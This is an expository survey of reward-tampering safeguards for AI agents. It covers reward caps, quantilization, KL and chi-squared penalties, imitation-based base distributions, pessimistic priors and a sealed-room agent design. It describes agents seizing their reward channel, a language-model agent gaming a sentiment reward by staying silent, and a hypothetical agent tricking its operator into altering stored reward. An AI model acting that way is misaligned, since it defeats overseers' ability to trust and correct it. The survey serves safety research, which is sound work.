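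An agent that maximizes expected value is reckless if the value of payoffs has no upper limit, and timid if it has one. A reckless agent will give up a sure payoff x for a chance p of any payoff worth more than x/p. An agent that would get nothing if tampering failed will tamper under the same condition, with h in place of x and ε in place of p.

Recklessness also leads to strange preferences in general. The St. Petersburg gamble offers a 1/2 chance of 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8 and so on, so its expected value is infinite. A reckless agent of this kind prefers the gamble to any of its possible prizes, so it would always want to trade its winnings for a new ticket. Beckstead and Thomas also show that, under weak assumptions, a reckless agent prefers any chance of an infinite payoff to any finite payoff.

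The blog post *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024) responds to the paradox by arguing that people may reasonably set formal decision theory aside when it gives bad results. But a program that maximizes expected return applies the same formula to every payoff unless its designer has built in an exception.

Timidity has drawbacks too. Suppose 10¹⁰ years of happy life are already very close to the upper limit of value. One gamble gives 10¹⁰ happy years if a coin lands heads and an hour of misery if it lands tails. Another gives 10⁸⁰ happy years for heads and an hour and one second of misery for tails. A timid agent can prefer the first, because the extra second of misery outweighs a 10⁷⁰-fold increase in happy years. Its choices can also depend on things it can't affect. If value has an upper limit, how much it matters to help people here depends on how well things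 went long ago in distant galaxies. An agent with a cap on its lifetime reward has the same problem on a smaller scale, since the value it puts on today's work depends on how much reward it collected last year.

Capping an agent's reward also doesn't stop it from acting on unlikely possibilities. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians can't quite rule out that the records of a happy past are fake. If the records are genuine, the world is already near the upper limit of value, so a policy that modestly benefits everyone alive adds almost nothing. A planner who accepts such a limit may therefore prefer a policy that benefits only a few people, and only if the records are fake. Similarly, an agent near its reward cap has little to gain in the likely case that its reward is safe, so its choices depend on unlikely cases in which its reward is in danger.

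Another possible response is to ignore very small probabilities, but the result then depends on how finely outcomes are divided. Ten years of happy life can play out in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below any reasonable threshold, so the rule would ignore them all. Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ignoring only the most extreme outcomes of a gamble, except to break ties. But if payoffs have no limit, a large enough payoff with a probability just above the threshold can still outweigh any sure payoff. With repeated tampering, the simple rule's answer also depends on whether the agent considers the tries separately or together. With a threshold of 1 percent, an agent that considers each try separately ignores a 0.1 percent chance of success, while an agent that considers 1,000 tries as one plan sees a 63 percent chance.

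How much timidity matters in practice depends on the task. A delivery robot loses nothing useful if its reward is capped, because nobody needs it to take risks for 10⁸⁰ deliveries. Beckstead and Thomas are mainly concerned with goods such as saved lives, where they find it implausible that further gains ever stop mattering. If a designer wants an agent to pursue such goods without limit, a cap will sometimes make it pass up an enormous benefit to avoid a slight risk. Without a cap, the agent is willing to give up a guaranteed benefit for a tiny chance of a large enough reward, including one it would get by seizing its own reward channel.

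## Does quantilization stop a small leak from dominating?

A cap on reward still leaves the agent free to choose the plan with the highest expected return, however strange that plan is. In a 2016 workshop paper, Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed restricting how the agent chooses. Her agent, a quantilizer, picks at random from the better plans that a trusted source, such as a person, might propose. If the trusted source hardly ever tampers, the quantilizer can't tamper often either, no matter how large the seized return M is.

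### How a quantilizer chooses

A quantilizer needs a base distribution p, which gives every plan a probability, such as the probability that a person in the same position would follow it. The agent ranks the plans from best to worst by expected return, including anything a residual leak adds. It keeps plans from the top of the ranking until their total base probability reaches q, counting only part of the last plan's probability if necessary. It then draws one of these plans at random, in proportion to the probability counted for each.

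The plans it keeps had a total probability of q and now have a total of 1, so each has become 1/q times as likely. If Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer chooses plan a, then for every plan

Q(a) ≤ p(a) / q.

Let b be the total base probability of all plans that involve tampering. Adding up the inequality over those plans gives

probability of tampering ≤ b / q.

If a person would tamper one time in a million and q = 0.01, the quantilizer tampers at most one time in 10,000. This limit doesn't depend on the leak strength ε or on M, so it is the same whether the seized return is 12 or 10³⁰⁸.

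The same argument works for any kind of harm, including kinds the designer hasn't thought of. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement of Taylor's work, reports that on average a quantilizer with q = 0.1 does at most 10 times as much harm as the base distribution, and one with q = 0.01 at most 100 times as much. Taylor also showed that no other agent with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected score. If no plan may become more than 1/q times as likely as in the base distribution, an agent scores highest by raising the top plans to that limit and dropping the rest, as a quantilizer does.

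### Tampering still enters abruptly

A quantilizer starts to tamper when the expected return puts tampering in the top fraction q of plans. Suppose the returns of honest plans are spread evenly between 0 and 10 under the base distribution, so the top 1 percent begins at 9.9. Suppose also that a successful attempt to tamper returns 1,000 and a failed one returns 9. An attempt then has an expected return of 9 + 991ε, which passes 9.9 when the leak strength ε is about 0.0009. At that point the probability of tampering jumps from zero to b/q, or one in 10,000, and stays there however strong the leak becomes.

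An agent that always takes the best plan would start tampering at a slightly higher leak strength, ε = 0.001, because it compares tampering with the best honest plan rather than with the 9.9 cutoff. From that point it would tamper every time. With q = 0.1 the cutoff is 9, so the quantilizer includes tampering among the plans it picks from at any leak strength above zero, but it picks tampering with a probability of only one in 100,000. Quantilization therefore keeps the jump in the probability of tampering small, but the jump is still sudden.

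The jump is small only if b is much smaller than q. Suppose one human plan in 10 million solves a hard problem. To be likely to find such a plan, the agent needs a q of about one in 10 million. If a person would tamper one time in a million, tampering plans are ten times as common as the top fraction the agent samples from. If they also score highest, the agent is certain to tamper. Quantilization therefore suits tasks in which good plans are much more common than tampering.

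The designer also has to know that b is small, and rare tampering is hard to rule out by observation. If people make n independent choices and never tamper, the designer can be 95 percent confident only that b is below about 3/n. Showing that b is below one in a million this way takes about three million choices without tampering, made by people who had the same opportunities to tamper as the agent.

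MIRI mentions another weakness, which arises when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad consequences. Suppose half of a person's usual plans have a hidden benefit of 100 and the other half a hidden harm of 100, so the person breaks even on average. The top 1 percent of plans by the agent's score could all come from the harmful half, and a quantilizer that picks from them would then do a harm of 100 every time. The guarantee limits harm to a multiple of the harm in the base distribution, but it doesn't account for the benefits that offset that harm there.

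### Many small choices

An agent that makes a long series of choices can quantilize each one separately or choose a whole policy at the start. The two methods can lead to very different probabilities of tampering. Suppose a six-digit code on a keypad gives access to the reward function, and the base distribution is random key presses, which produce the right code one time in a million. If the agent quantilizes over whole six-digit sequences with q = 0.1, it enters the right code at most one time in 100,000.

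If the agent instead quantilizes each keypress separately with the same q, the limit is much weaker. Each digit has a base probability of 0.1, so the top tenth contains exactly one digit. If the next digit of the code always has the highest score, the agent is certain to enter the whole code. Each choice makes the correct digit 10 times as likely, so six choices make the whole code a million times as likely. In general, quantilizing each of T steps can make a course of action up to (1/q)ᵀ times as likely, while quantilizing whole policies can make it at most 1/q times as likely.

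A designer could make up for this by choosing a q close to 1 at each step, but the agent would then behave almost exactly like the base distribution. Keeping the total factor at 100 over 1,000 steps requires a q of about 0.995, which lets the agent discard only the worst half percent of its options at each step.

Quantilizing whole policies avoids the multiplication, but then b is the probability that the trusted source tampers at least once in the agent's whole working period. A person who tampers on one day in a million has about a 0.3 percent chance of doing so within 3,000 days. With q = 0.01, the guarantee allows a 30 percent chance that the agent tampers in that time. The agent must also judge a policy for the whole period before starting work.

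Another option is to limit how often the agent reaches each state. If the designer knows the Markov decision process, standard optimization methods can find the policy with the highest return among those that visit no state more than 1/q times as often as the base policy. In the keypad example, the base policy reaches the completed-code state one time in a million, so with q = 0.1 the agent reaches it at most one time in 100,000, even though it chooses key by key. This works only if the state description includes whatever makes a situation dangerous. Otherwise the agent can still do harm through an unusual sequence of individually ordinary states.

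### When few states give false rewards

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) applies quantilization to an agent that has to learn from rewards that may be false. In the paper's model, the true (intended) reward and the observed reward lie between 0 and 1 and can differ only in corrupt states. For example, a household robot may find that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then reports the maximum.

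If any pattern of corruption is possible, no agent can be sure of doing well. For every world, there is another in which the true rewards are reversed but corruption leaves the agent's observations the same. The robot can't tell whether the shower reward is false and the reward for baking cakes is real, or the other way around. Everitt and colleagues prove that any policy's worst-case regret is then at least half that of the worst possible policy.

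They therefore assume that at most k of the N states are corrupt. They also assume that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that high rewards are common, meaning that for any δ between 0 and 1, at most a share δ of the states have a true reward below δ. Their agent first visits every state, then picks one uniformly at random from those whose observed reward is at least δ, and stays there.

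At least (1 − δ)N states pass this threshold, and at most k of them are corrupt. The agent therefore ends up in a corrupt state with probability at most k/((1 − δ)N), and otherwise gets a true reward of at least δ per step. Its average true reward is at least

δ × [1 − k / ((1 − δ)N)].

The best choice is δ = 1 − √(k/N), which guarantees a true reward of at least (1 − √(k/N))² per step. Since no policy can earn more than 1 per step, the agent loses at most about 0.06 per step if 0.1 percent of the states are corrupt, 0.19 if 1 percent are, and 0.53 if 10 percent are. Under the same assumptions, an agent that maximizes observed reward can lose almost all of the true reward, and so can an agent that tries to infer the true reward and maximize it.

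Here k/N, the chance that a randomly picked state is corrupt, corresponds to b. Everitt and colleagues considered assuming instead that observed and true rewards never differ by much, but they rejected that assumption because it fails in all their examples. In the shower example, the observed reward is 1 and the true reward may be 0. The agent's protection comes from the small number of corrupt states, not from a limit on the size of the error.

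Tampering can be rare or common, depending on what the agent samples from. Suppose one action leads to a good state and 99 others all lead to the same corrupt state. An agent that picks an action at random ends up in the corrupt state 99% of the time, but one that picks a state at random ends up there half the time. Likewise, many policies may get their reward from one corrupt state, so choosing randomly among high-scoring policies may not help. Everitt and colleagues describe a more general agent that samples policies whose rewards come from separate groups of states. Its guarantee is often much weaker, and it needs far too much data and computation to be practical.

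They also tested the simple agent in a small gridworld with one corrupt tile, which has an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. The gridworld has one, two or four goal tiles, each with a true reward of 0.9, and the empty tiles have a true reward of 0.1. The table gives average true rewards over 100 runs of a million steps, with a threshold of 0.8 for the quantilizing agent. The last column gives the average true reward for an agent that picks at random, with equal probability, from the goal tiles and the corrupt tile and then stays there.

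| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Quantilizing agent | Random choice among high-reward tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.72 |

The Q-learning agent spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile, whatever the number of goals. The quantilizing agent did much better with two or four goals, but its results varied widely between runs because an agent that settles on the corrupt tile stays there. With one goal, it did far worse than random choice, and Everitt and colleagues don't explain why.

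They expect quantilization to work differently on two kinds of problem. In a boat race where an agent got a high score by circling in a lagoon, circling scored only about 20 percent more than winning. A quantilizer would give up little observed reward by including many winning policies in its selection. A hijacked reward channel might give vastly more reward than doing the intended task, so a quantilizer would give up a lot of observed reward. But hijacking may require a very deliberate sequence of actions, which would make it rare in the base distribution.

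### A penalty for leaving the base distribution

Quantilization puts a hard limit on how much more likely a plan can become. A softer method subtracts a penalty from the agent's score for moving away from the base distribution p. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) note in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that developers train leading language models this way, using the model's behavior before reinforcement learning as the base. The usual penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of ln(π(a)/p(a)) over the agent's own choices, where π(a) is the probability that the agent chooses plan a. The divergence is measured in nats.

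To see how this affects tampering, suppose all honest plans have the same expected return and all tampering plans have a return that is higher by Δ. In the basic model, Δ is the net gain from an attempt, ε(M − h + c) − c. If the agent tampers with probability x, it maximizes

xΔ − β [x ln(x/b) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − b))].

Setting the derivative with respect to x to zero gives

x / (1 − x) = b / (1 − b) × exp(Δ/β).

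So the odds of tampering are the odds under the base distribution multiplied by exp(Δ/β). The results below are for b equal to one in a million.

| Δ/β | Probability of tampering |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% |
| 5 | 0.015% |
| 10 | 2.2% |
| 15 | 77% |
| 20 | 99.8% |

As with entropy regularization, the probability of tampering changes continuously with the leak strength but can rise very quickly. When h = 10, c = 1, M = 1,000 and β = 1, tampering goes from rare to nearly certain as the leak grows from 1.1 percent to 2.1 percent. If M is a million, the same change happens as the leak grows from 11 to 21 parts per million. With the penalty, the leak can be about 15 times as strong as with a plain maximizer before tampering becomes more likely than not, but this threshold is still inversely proportional to M.

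A larger β would reduce tampering, but it would also weaken the agent's incentive to do its task well. Suppose M is a million and the leak is 0.1 percent, so Δ is about 999. To keep the probability of tampering below one in 10,000, β has to be at least 217. With that penalty, if one honest plan earns 10 more than another, its probability relative to the other rises by only about 5 percent from the base distribution, so the agent mostly copies that distribution. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 limits tampering equally well and still draws nearly all its plans from the best 1 percent of honest ones.

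Cohen and colleagues ran into this problem when training a language model. Once their agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the reward outweighed a fixed penalty. A penalty large enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning anything, so they switched to a fixed budget for the total divergence over an episode.

### Which measure of divergence?

No payoff, however large, can outweigh a budget, but the amount of tampering a budget permits depends on how it measures divergence. KL divergence is an average of logarithms, so even an enormous increase in the probability of one plan adds little to it. If b is one in a million, an agent that always tampers has a divergence of only 13.8 nats.

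Chi-squared divergence, another common measure, averages the square of π(a)/p(a) − 1 over the base distribution. It is about a million for an agent that always tampers. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of plans. The table below compares the measures, setting each budget to the divergence of a quantilizer with q = 0.01.

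| What the designer limits | Budget | Highest possible probability of tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Largest ratio π(a)/p(a) | 100 | 0.01% |
| Chi-squared divergence | 99 | 1% |
| KL divergence | 4.6 nats | 38% |
| Total variation distance | 0.99 | 99% |

An agent may thus have the same KL divergence from the base distribution as a quantilizer and still tamper more than a third of the time. Total variation is the least useful measure. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a limit on total variation, only the actions with the highest expected return become more likely. With a limit of 0.1, the probability of tampering could rise from zero under the base distribution to 10 percent. A finite KL divergence at least ensures that anything impossible under the base distribution remains impossible.

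Chi-squared divergence can also serve as a penalty. If the agent subtracts λ times the divergence from its score, its probability of tampering is

x = b [1 + (1 − b)Δ / (2λ)],

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. The probability now rises in a straight line with Δ instead of exponentially. At Δ/λ = 20 it is 11 in a million, whereas the KL penalty at Δ/β = 20 already permits near-certain tampering. Of the methods compared here, this one comes closest to making a small incentive produce only a small amount of tampering. It still has no cap that holds for every payoff, and at Δ/λ of about two million the agent always tampers.

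### Rare but enormous errors

So far b has been a single number, and every tampering plan has yielded the same false reward. In practice, an agent might find many ways to obtain false reward, with larger amounts rarer. It then matters how quickly the probability of a reward error falls as its size increases. The error is light-tailed if this probability falls at least exponentially and heavy-tailed if it falls more slowly.

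*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies KL penalties when the reward contains errors. If the errors are light-tailed, weakening the penalty lets the optimal policy become arbitrarily useful. If they are heavy-tailed, some policies get arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the base model.

For example, suppose the base distribution has a probability of 1/V² of choosing a plan whose reward is too high by at least V, for any V above 1. Plans whose reward is too high by at least a million then have a probability of 10⁻¹². An agent that moves 0.1 percent of its choices to such plans gains at least 1,000 in expected reward, while diverging from the base distribution by only about 0.02 nats. If it instead moves 0.001 percent of its choices to plans whose reward is too high by at least 10¹⁰, it gains at least 100,000, and the divergence falls to about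 0.0003 nats. This agent behaves like the base distribution 99.999 percent of the time, so it is hardly more useful, despite its much higher expected reward.

The same method doesn't work when the error distribution has light tails. If the probability of an error of V or more is e⁻ⱽ, each extra unit of expected reward gained this way requires roughly one more nat of divergence.

Kwa and colleagues measured the errors of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training, and found them consistent with light tails. They warn that errors in future sources of reward may be heavy-tailed, since such distributions are common in the real world. They also measured only scores for text, and the errors might be distributed very differently for an agent that can write its own reward. A cap on reward rules out heavy tails because no error can exceed the cap, but a KL-penalized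 agent may still tamper if the cap is high compared with β.

A quantilizer bounds the average error even with heavy tails, as long as the average error under the base distribution is finite. In the example with probability 1/V², that average is at most 2 if errors smaller than 1 count as 1, so with q = 0.01 the quantilizer's average error is at most 2/0.01 = 200. A chi-squared budget gives a similar guarantee only if the variance of the error is finite, which it isn't in this example.

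### Building a quantilizer and keeping it one

An agent can quantilize by drawing plans from the base distribution, scoring them and choosing randomly among the top fraction q. A few hundred samples are enough for q = 0.01, but a q of one in a billion takes billions. The post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests instead asking a generative model, a program trained to produce new examples like those in its data, for high-scoring plans directly. The post expresses doubt that quantilizing makes such a model much more useful for safety.

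LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a design one could build. In a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization, one participant likewise said that training a quantilizer is an open problem. The KL penalty has a weaker guarantee, but developers already know how to train with it.

Even a working quantilizer has no particular reason to remain one. If it improves its own program or builds a second agent to help with its task, its objective doesn't require the result to be a quantilizer too. A reward maximizer might do the job better, but nothing would limit its response to a leak.

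MIRI replies that the guarantee also covers the decision to delegate. If handing the work to a maximizer is very unlikely under the base distribution, the quantilizer rarely does it. How unlikely it is depends on the task. A warehouse manager will hardly ever respond to a late delivery by building a reward-maximizing agent. But suppose the base distribution describes machine-learning engineers, and one in 200 of their plans for a hard problem is to train such an agent. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer may then do so half the time.

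### Imitations of a trusted source

We don't know the exact probabilities with which people choose their plans, so the base distribution will usually be a model trained to imitate them. Cohen and colleagues argue that even a very good imitator can give dangerous plans too much probability. Suppose the people never tamper, but the imitator gives tampering a probability of one in a million. The imitator's training error, usually measured as the KL divergence of the people's behavior from the imitator's, can still be almost zero. Yet an optimizer that stays close to the imitator can sometimes tamper.

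Collecting more data may not solve this. Cohen and colleagues analyze an ideal imitator that considers every computer program that might describe the people's behavior, giving shorter programs more weight. For each program, another makes the same predictions until some new event occurs, then predicts reward-maximizing behavior. If describing the event and the switch takes only 20 extra bits, the second program has at least about a millionth of the weight of the first. No amount of data from before the event can distinguish the two.

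Once the event occurs, the imitator therefore gives the reward-maximizing policy a probability of at least about one in a million, however many human actions it has learned from. An agent with a KL budget of around 14 nats can then follow that policy for the rest of its existence, and it will tamper if maximum reward requires it. As the data grows, the simplest events are no longer new, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest new event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit.

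A quantilizer that relies on this imitator has the same weakness. Its guarantee uses the imitator's b, which may be much higher than b for the people it imitates. If the switch takes 20 extra bits and q = 0.01, the guarantee still limits the probability of tampering to about 1 in 10,000. If the switch takes only six extra bits, the imitator's b is about 1 in 64, which is more than q, so the guarantee gives no protection.

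No real system can consider every possible program, so Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in a language model, Mixtral. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation and rewarded it for positive sentiment in the student's replies. Mixtral wrote the student's part and also served as the base distribution for the teacher. With a budget of 20 nats for the whole conversation, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the program that measured sentiment gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. With 10 nats, the agent managed this only part of the time.

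The agent used most of its divergence budget in the first few replies. After both sides had been silent a few times, Mixtral predicted more silence, so continuing took hardly any more divergence. Empty replies were at least as frequent in longer conversations with the same total budget. A small average divergence per word therefore doesn't show that an agent is behaving normally. When another language model compared transcripts, it chose the untrained teacher's over the 20-nat agent's 89 percent of the time and over the 10-nat agent's 85 percent.

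A budget of 10 nats allows the agent to always produce a pattern that the base model produces about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep saying nothing to a student who is talking to them. They conclude that the imitator is more likely than people are to behave in simple, repetitive ways, and that reinforcement learning exploits the difference. The agent in this experiment was gaming a poor reward function and had no way to tamper, so the result supports the argument about imitators but doesn't show that an agent would exploit the same difference to seize its reward channel.

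Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator, which assigns each action the lowest probability given by any still-plausible model of the people it imitates. If the true model is among the plausible ones, the imitator never overestimates how often those people would tamper.

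## Can a conservative prior make an agent disregard a small leak?

The pessimistic imitator is cautious about what trusted people would do. An agent can be similarly cautious about the world. If it doesn't know whether a hidden route to its reward channel works, it can plan as if the route were closed. This pessimism changes how the agent uses its probabilities. The designer can instead make the probabilities themselves conservative by choosing a prior (the probabilities the agent starts with before it observes anything) that makes leaks very improbable.

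### Planning for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent with a list of world models, each of which predicts the observations and rewards that would follow any course of action. The agent weights each model by its probability of being true and updates the weights by Bayes' rule as observations come in. When it has to act, it selects a set of plausible models, adding them from most to least probable until their total weight exceeds a threshold β (unrelated to the β of the KL penalty). It values each plan by the lowest expected return that any of these models predicts, and chooses the plan with the highest value.

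In the earlier example with h = 10, c = 1 and M = 1,000, the agent has two models. It gives a weight of 99 percent to the model with an exact cut and 1 percent to the leak model, in which tampering always works.

| Plan | Return in the no-leak model (99%) | Return in the leak model (1%) | Expected return | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do the task | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Attempt to tamper | 9 | 1,000 | 18.91 | 9 |

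An agent that maximizes expected return gains 8.91 by trying to tamper. The pessimist does its task because the task returns 10 and the worst case of tampering returns 9. It would do the same even if M were 10³⁰⁸, because the worst case doesn't include that payoff.

The pessimist can still switch to tampering just as abruptly, but only in response to evidence. It drops the no-leak model once the weight of the leak model alone exceeds β. With β = 0.99, that takes observations about 9,800 times as likely with the leak as without it, whatever the size of M. An expected-return maximizer, by contrast, switches when the leak model's weight passes about 0.1 percent, and that threshold falls as M grows.

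The pessimist also has no reason to look for the evidence. Suppose a test would show whether tampering works but lose 0.1 of reward. For the maximizer, testing first and tampering only if it works gains 9.8. In the no-leak model, the same plan returns 9.9 instead of 10, so the pessimist skips the test. Cohen and Hutter apply similar reasoning to a case like Cohen's magic box, where the reward may depend on either an operator's satisfaction or the number someone types. A pessimist that finds both models plausible expects little reward from typing the number itself, because that wouldn't satisfy the operator. Cohen and Hutter call this argument informal and want more rigor before anyone relies on it.

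The example works only because the 1 percent is doubt about which model is true. If the agent is sure that the route exists and that each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, as with a lottery ticket, the attempt is worth 18.91 under every plausible model, so a pessimistic agent also values it at 18.91. A mixed objective can cause the same problem. If the agent knows that tampering works and that ordinary reward has a weight of 1 percent in its score, every plausible model includes the leak, so pessimism about the leak no longer deters it.

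### Events without a precedent

If β is close enough to 1, a pessimistic agent has another reason not to tamper, because it also keeps models in which tampering ends badly. For any event that has never happened, a disaster model matches the true model until the event first occurs, then predicts zero reward forever. Rewards in this design lie between 0 and 1, so no outcome is worse. The two models predict the same observations until the event occurs, so no earlier evidence can favor one over the other.

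While the disaster model remains plausible, any action that would trigger the event has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses another action. If every action has a worst-case value of zero, the agent asks its mentor, a person or trusted program, to choose for it. This can happen even when the event is harmless and unavoidable but has never happened before, such as the agent's thousandth action.

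Let D be the weight of the disaster model at the start. Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of the agent ever being the first to cause the event is at most

(1 − β) / D.

The bound holds because, in Bayesian updating, unlucky observations have at most a 1/n chance of ever lowering the true model's weight to 1/n of its starting value. Until the event happens, the disaster model's weight changes in proportion to the true model's weight. If D is 0.0005 and the designer accepts a 1 percent risk, β has to be 0.999995.

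The designer doesn't have to describe the event or even think of it, as long as it is simple enough for a model within the agent's computing limits to detect from the agent's history. Tampering may well be simple enough. If so, the sure 1 percent chance no longer tempts the agent, because one plausible model predicts no reward at all after an attempt. But disaster models for more complicated events tend to have less weight. If D is a million times smaller, 1 − β has to be a million times smaller too.

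If the mentor ever tampers and the rewards continue, the agent loses this protection, because its observations refute the model in which such tampering leads to disaster. That still leaves the models in which more ambitious kinds of tampering, which nobody has tried, lead to disaster.

### Worst cases over sets of probabilities

Infra-Bayesianism is a decision theory that also relies on worst cases. It distinguishes ordinary uncertainty, where an agent has reasonable grounds for its probabilities, from Knightian uncertainty, where it has none. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) explains that the agent averages over the first and assumes the worst about the second. In the example, the attempt is worth 18.91 if the agent treats the 1 percent as an ordinary probability, but only 9 if it treats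 the existence of the leak as Knightian. Whether the agent tampers therefore depends on how the designer classifies the uncertainty.

In many intermediate cases, the agent knows something about the probability but not its exact value. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) represents such a belief as a set of probability distributions and defines the expected value of a plan as the lowest value over the set. Suppose the agent believes only that the leak strength ε is between 0 and 1 percent. The worst case for tampering is ε = 0, so the agent does its task. If the range is instead 0.2 to 1 percent, the worst-case value of tampering is 9 + 991 × 0.002, or about 10.98, so the agent tampers.

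The agent's choice again depends on M. If the lowest probability in its range is one in a million, the agent won't try to tamper when M is 1,000. But when M is a billion, the attempt is worth about 1,009 even in the worst case. The agent will refrain at every M only if its range of probabilities includes zero.

Learning can remove zero from the range. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* studies learners with low regret, which in the long run earn about as much as the best guarantee that holds in their actual environment. If tampering guarantees a high return and the learner's hypotheses include that possibility, a learner with low regret must discover this and tamper.

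Aryal and colleagues built the first working reinforcement learning agent based on this theory, for simple problems in which the environment has no changing state. It had lower worst-case regret than classical agents in an environment with Knightian uncertainty. Its update rule also tracks the value of possibilities that observations have ruled out, so that the agent doesn't abandon a plan just because part of it has been carried out.

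### How fast must credence fall?

A designer can instead leave the agent maximizing expected return and give it a prior that makes leaks improbable. Let ε(M) be the agent's credence in a leak that would return M. The net gain from an attempt is then

ε(M) × (M − h + c) − c.

If h and c stay fixed while M grows, the first term approaches zero only if ε(M) × M does, which means credence has to fall faster than 1/M. The table gives the net gain for h = 10 and c = 1. In every row, the agent's credence is 1 percent when M is 1,000.

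| Credence falls in proportion to | M = 1,000 | M = 1 million | M = 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/√M | 8.91 | 315 | 9,999 |
| 1/M | 8.91 | 9.00 | 9.00 |
| 1/M² | 8.91 | −0.99 | −1.00 |

In the bottom row, large payoffs no longer give the agent a reason to tamper, because it would only lose the attempt cost. However, it still tampers when M is 1,000. Making credence fall steeply as the payoff grows protects against enormous payoffs, but for moderate ones the designer also has to make credence low to begin with.

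Several leak hypotheses can also support the same plan, and their contributions add up. Suppose the agent has one hypothesis for M = 1,000, one for 10,000, one for 100,000 and so on without end, each with a credence of 10/M. The credences add up to only about 1.1 percent, but each hypothesis adds 10 to the plan's expected return, so that return is infinite.

Theorists often use a simplicity prior like the ideal imitator's, in which each extra bit of description halves a hypothesis's weight. But the payoff a hypothesis predicts can grow much faster than the length of its description. The prior would need more than 1,000 extra bits to offset a return of 10³⁰⁸, and a program needs far fewer to specify that the agent writes the largest number its hardware can store.

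*Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) proves that, under priors of this type, a computable utility function has well-defined expected values only if it is bounded. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) proves that an agent can't use expected utility to choose between policies if its utility function is computable, unbounded and dependent on what it perceives, as observed reward is. De Blanc suggests that the simplest solution may be a bounded utility function, and also mentions considering fewer hypotheses.

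### The leverage penalty

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, illustrated the same difficulty in 2007 with a story he called Pascal's mugging. In the version in *Pascal's Muggle*, a stranger asks for five dollars and offers to use powers from outside our universe to save a googolplex of lives (a 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros). A simplicity prior could offset a payoff that large only if the stranger's story took more than 10¹⁰⁰ bits to describe.

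The economist Robin Hanson proposed a further penalty, called a leverage penalty, which lowers the probability of a hypothesis in proportion to the number of people the agent could affect if the hypothesis were true. Very few people can each be solely responsible for the fate of the same X others, so a person picked at random has at most about a 100/X chance of being in that position.

Applied to reward, this gives a leak a prior probability of k/M for some constant k, as in the middle row of the table. The net gain doesn't vanish as M grows but approaches k − c. Now suppose the agent sees evidence that is L times as likely if the leak exists as if it doesn't. Its credence rises to about kL/M, provided this is still small, and tampering pays when

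L > c / k.

With k = 0.01 and c = 1, evidence with a ratio of just over 100 is enough, whether M is a billion or 10³⁰⁸. Yudkowsky likewise concludes that how seriously to take the stranger's offer depends on the strength of the evidence, not on the number of lives. This stops enormous payoffs from dominating by themselves, but an agent that can read the documentation of its own reward system could easily find evidence with a ratio of 100.

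Hanson's reasoning also applies poorly to reward. It relies on few people being able to have power over very many others, but an agent needs no power over anyone to store a large number in a memory register. An agent that can write 10 there can usually write 10³⁰⁸ too. A designer can still impose the penalty, but Hanson's argument gives no reason to think the resulting beliefs are accurate.

With a steeper penalty, the agent needs more evidence as M grows, and eventually no evidence is enough. Yudkowsky imagines someone who gives the stranger's claim a prior probability of one in a googolplex. The stranger tears open the sky, and the person still refuses to pay, because the chance that their brain is malfunctioning will always be higher than one in a googolplex. The same person later rejects a theory of physics that fits all the data, because it implies that humanity could have a googolplex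 descendants. A prior of 10⁻⁶⁸, by contrast, takes only about 226 bits of evidence to overcome, and the eyes send the brain about a million bits per second. Yudkowsky is uneasy about the leverage penalty but sees no better candidate than combining it with a simplicity prior.

An agent that can never believe in a leak would be wrong about its own machinery, though a designer might welcome such an agent. It couldn't help engineers find the leak, and it wouldn't know to avoid damaging the reward program by accident. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, a forum post that defends priors against huge payoffs, concedes that an agent with such a prior may still take some long-shot gambles and that evidence may override the prior.

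### An agent in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) combines a skeptical prior with a physical barrier. The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and a reward between 0 and 1. The agent maximizes only its reward in the current episode. If the operator opens the door, the episode ends and its remaining rewards are all zero. The agent can affect the outside world only through the operator, and the episode's rewards are already fixed by the time the operator leaves the room, so no causal path leads from the agent's actions through the outside world to those rewards.

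A leak can still survive in the agent's model. The computer has to store the rewards, and the agent may suspect that its reward is the number in memory, not the number the operator typed. If nobody has ever altered the memory, both hypotheses fit everything the agent has observed. The agent could therefore try to trick the operator into starting an outside process that later changes the memory. Cohen and colleagues conclude that "nice" properties of a causal influence diagram don't guarantee that the agent behaves "nicely".

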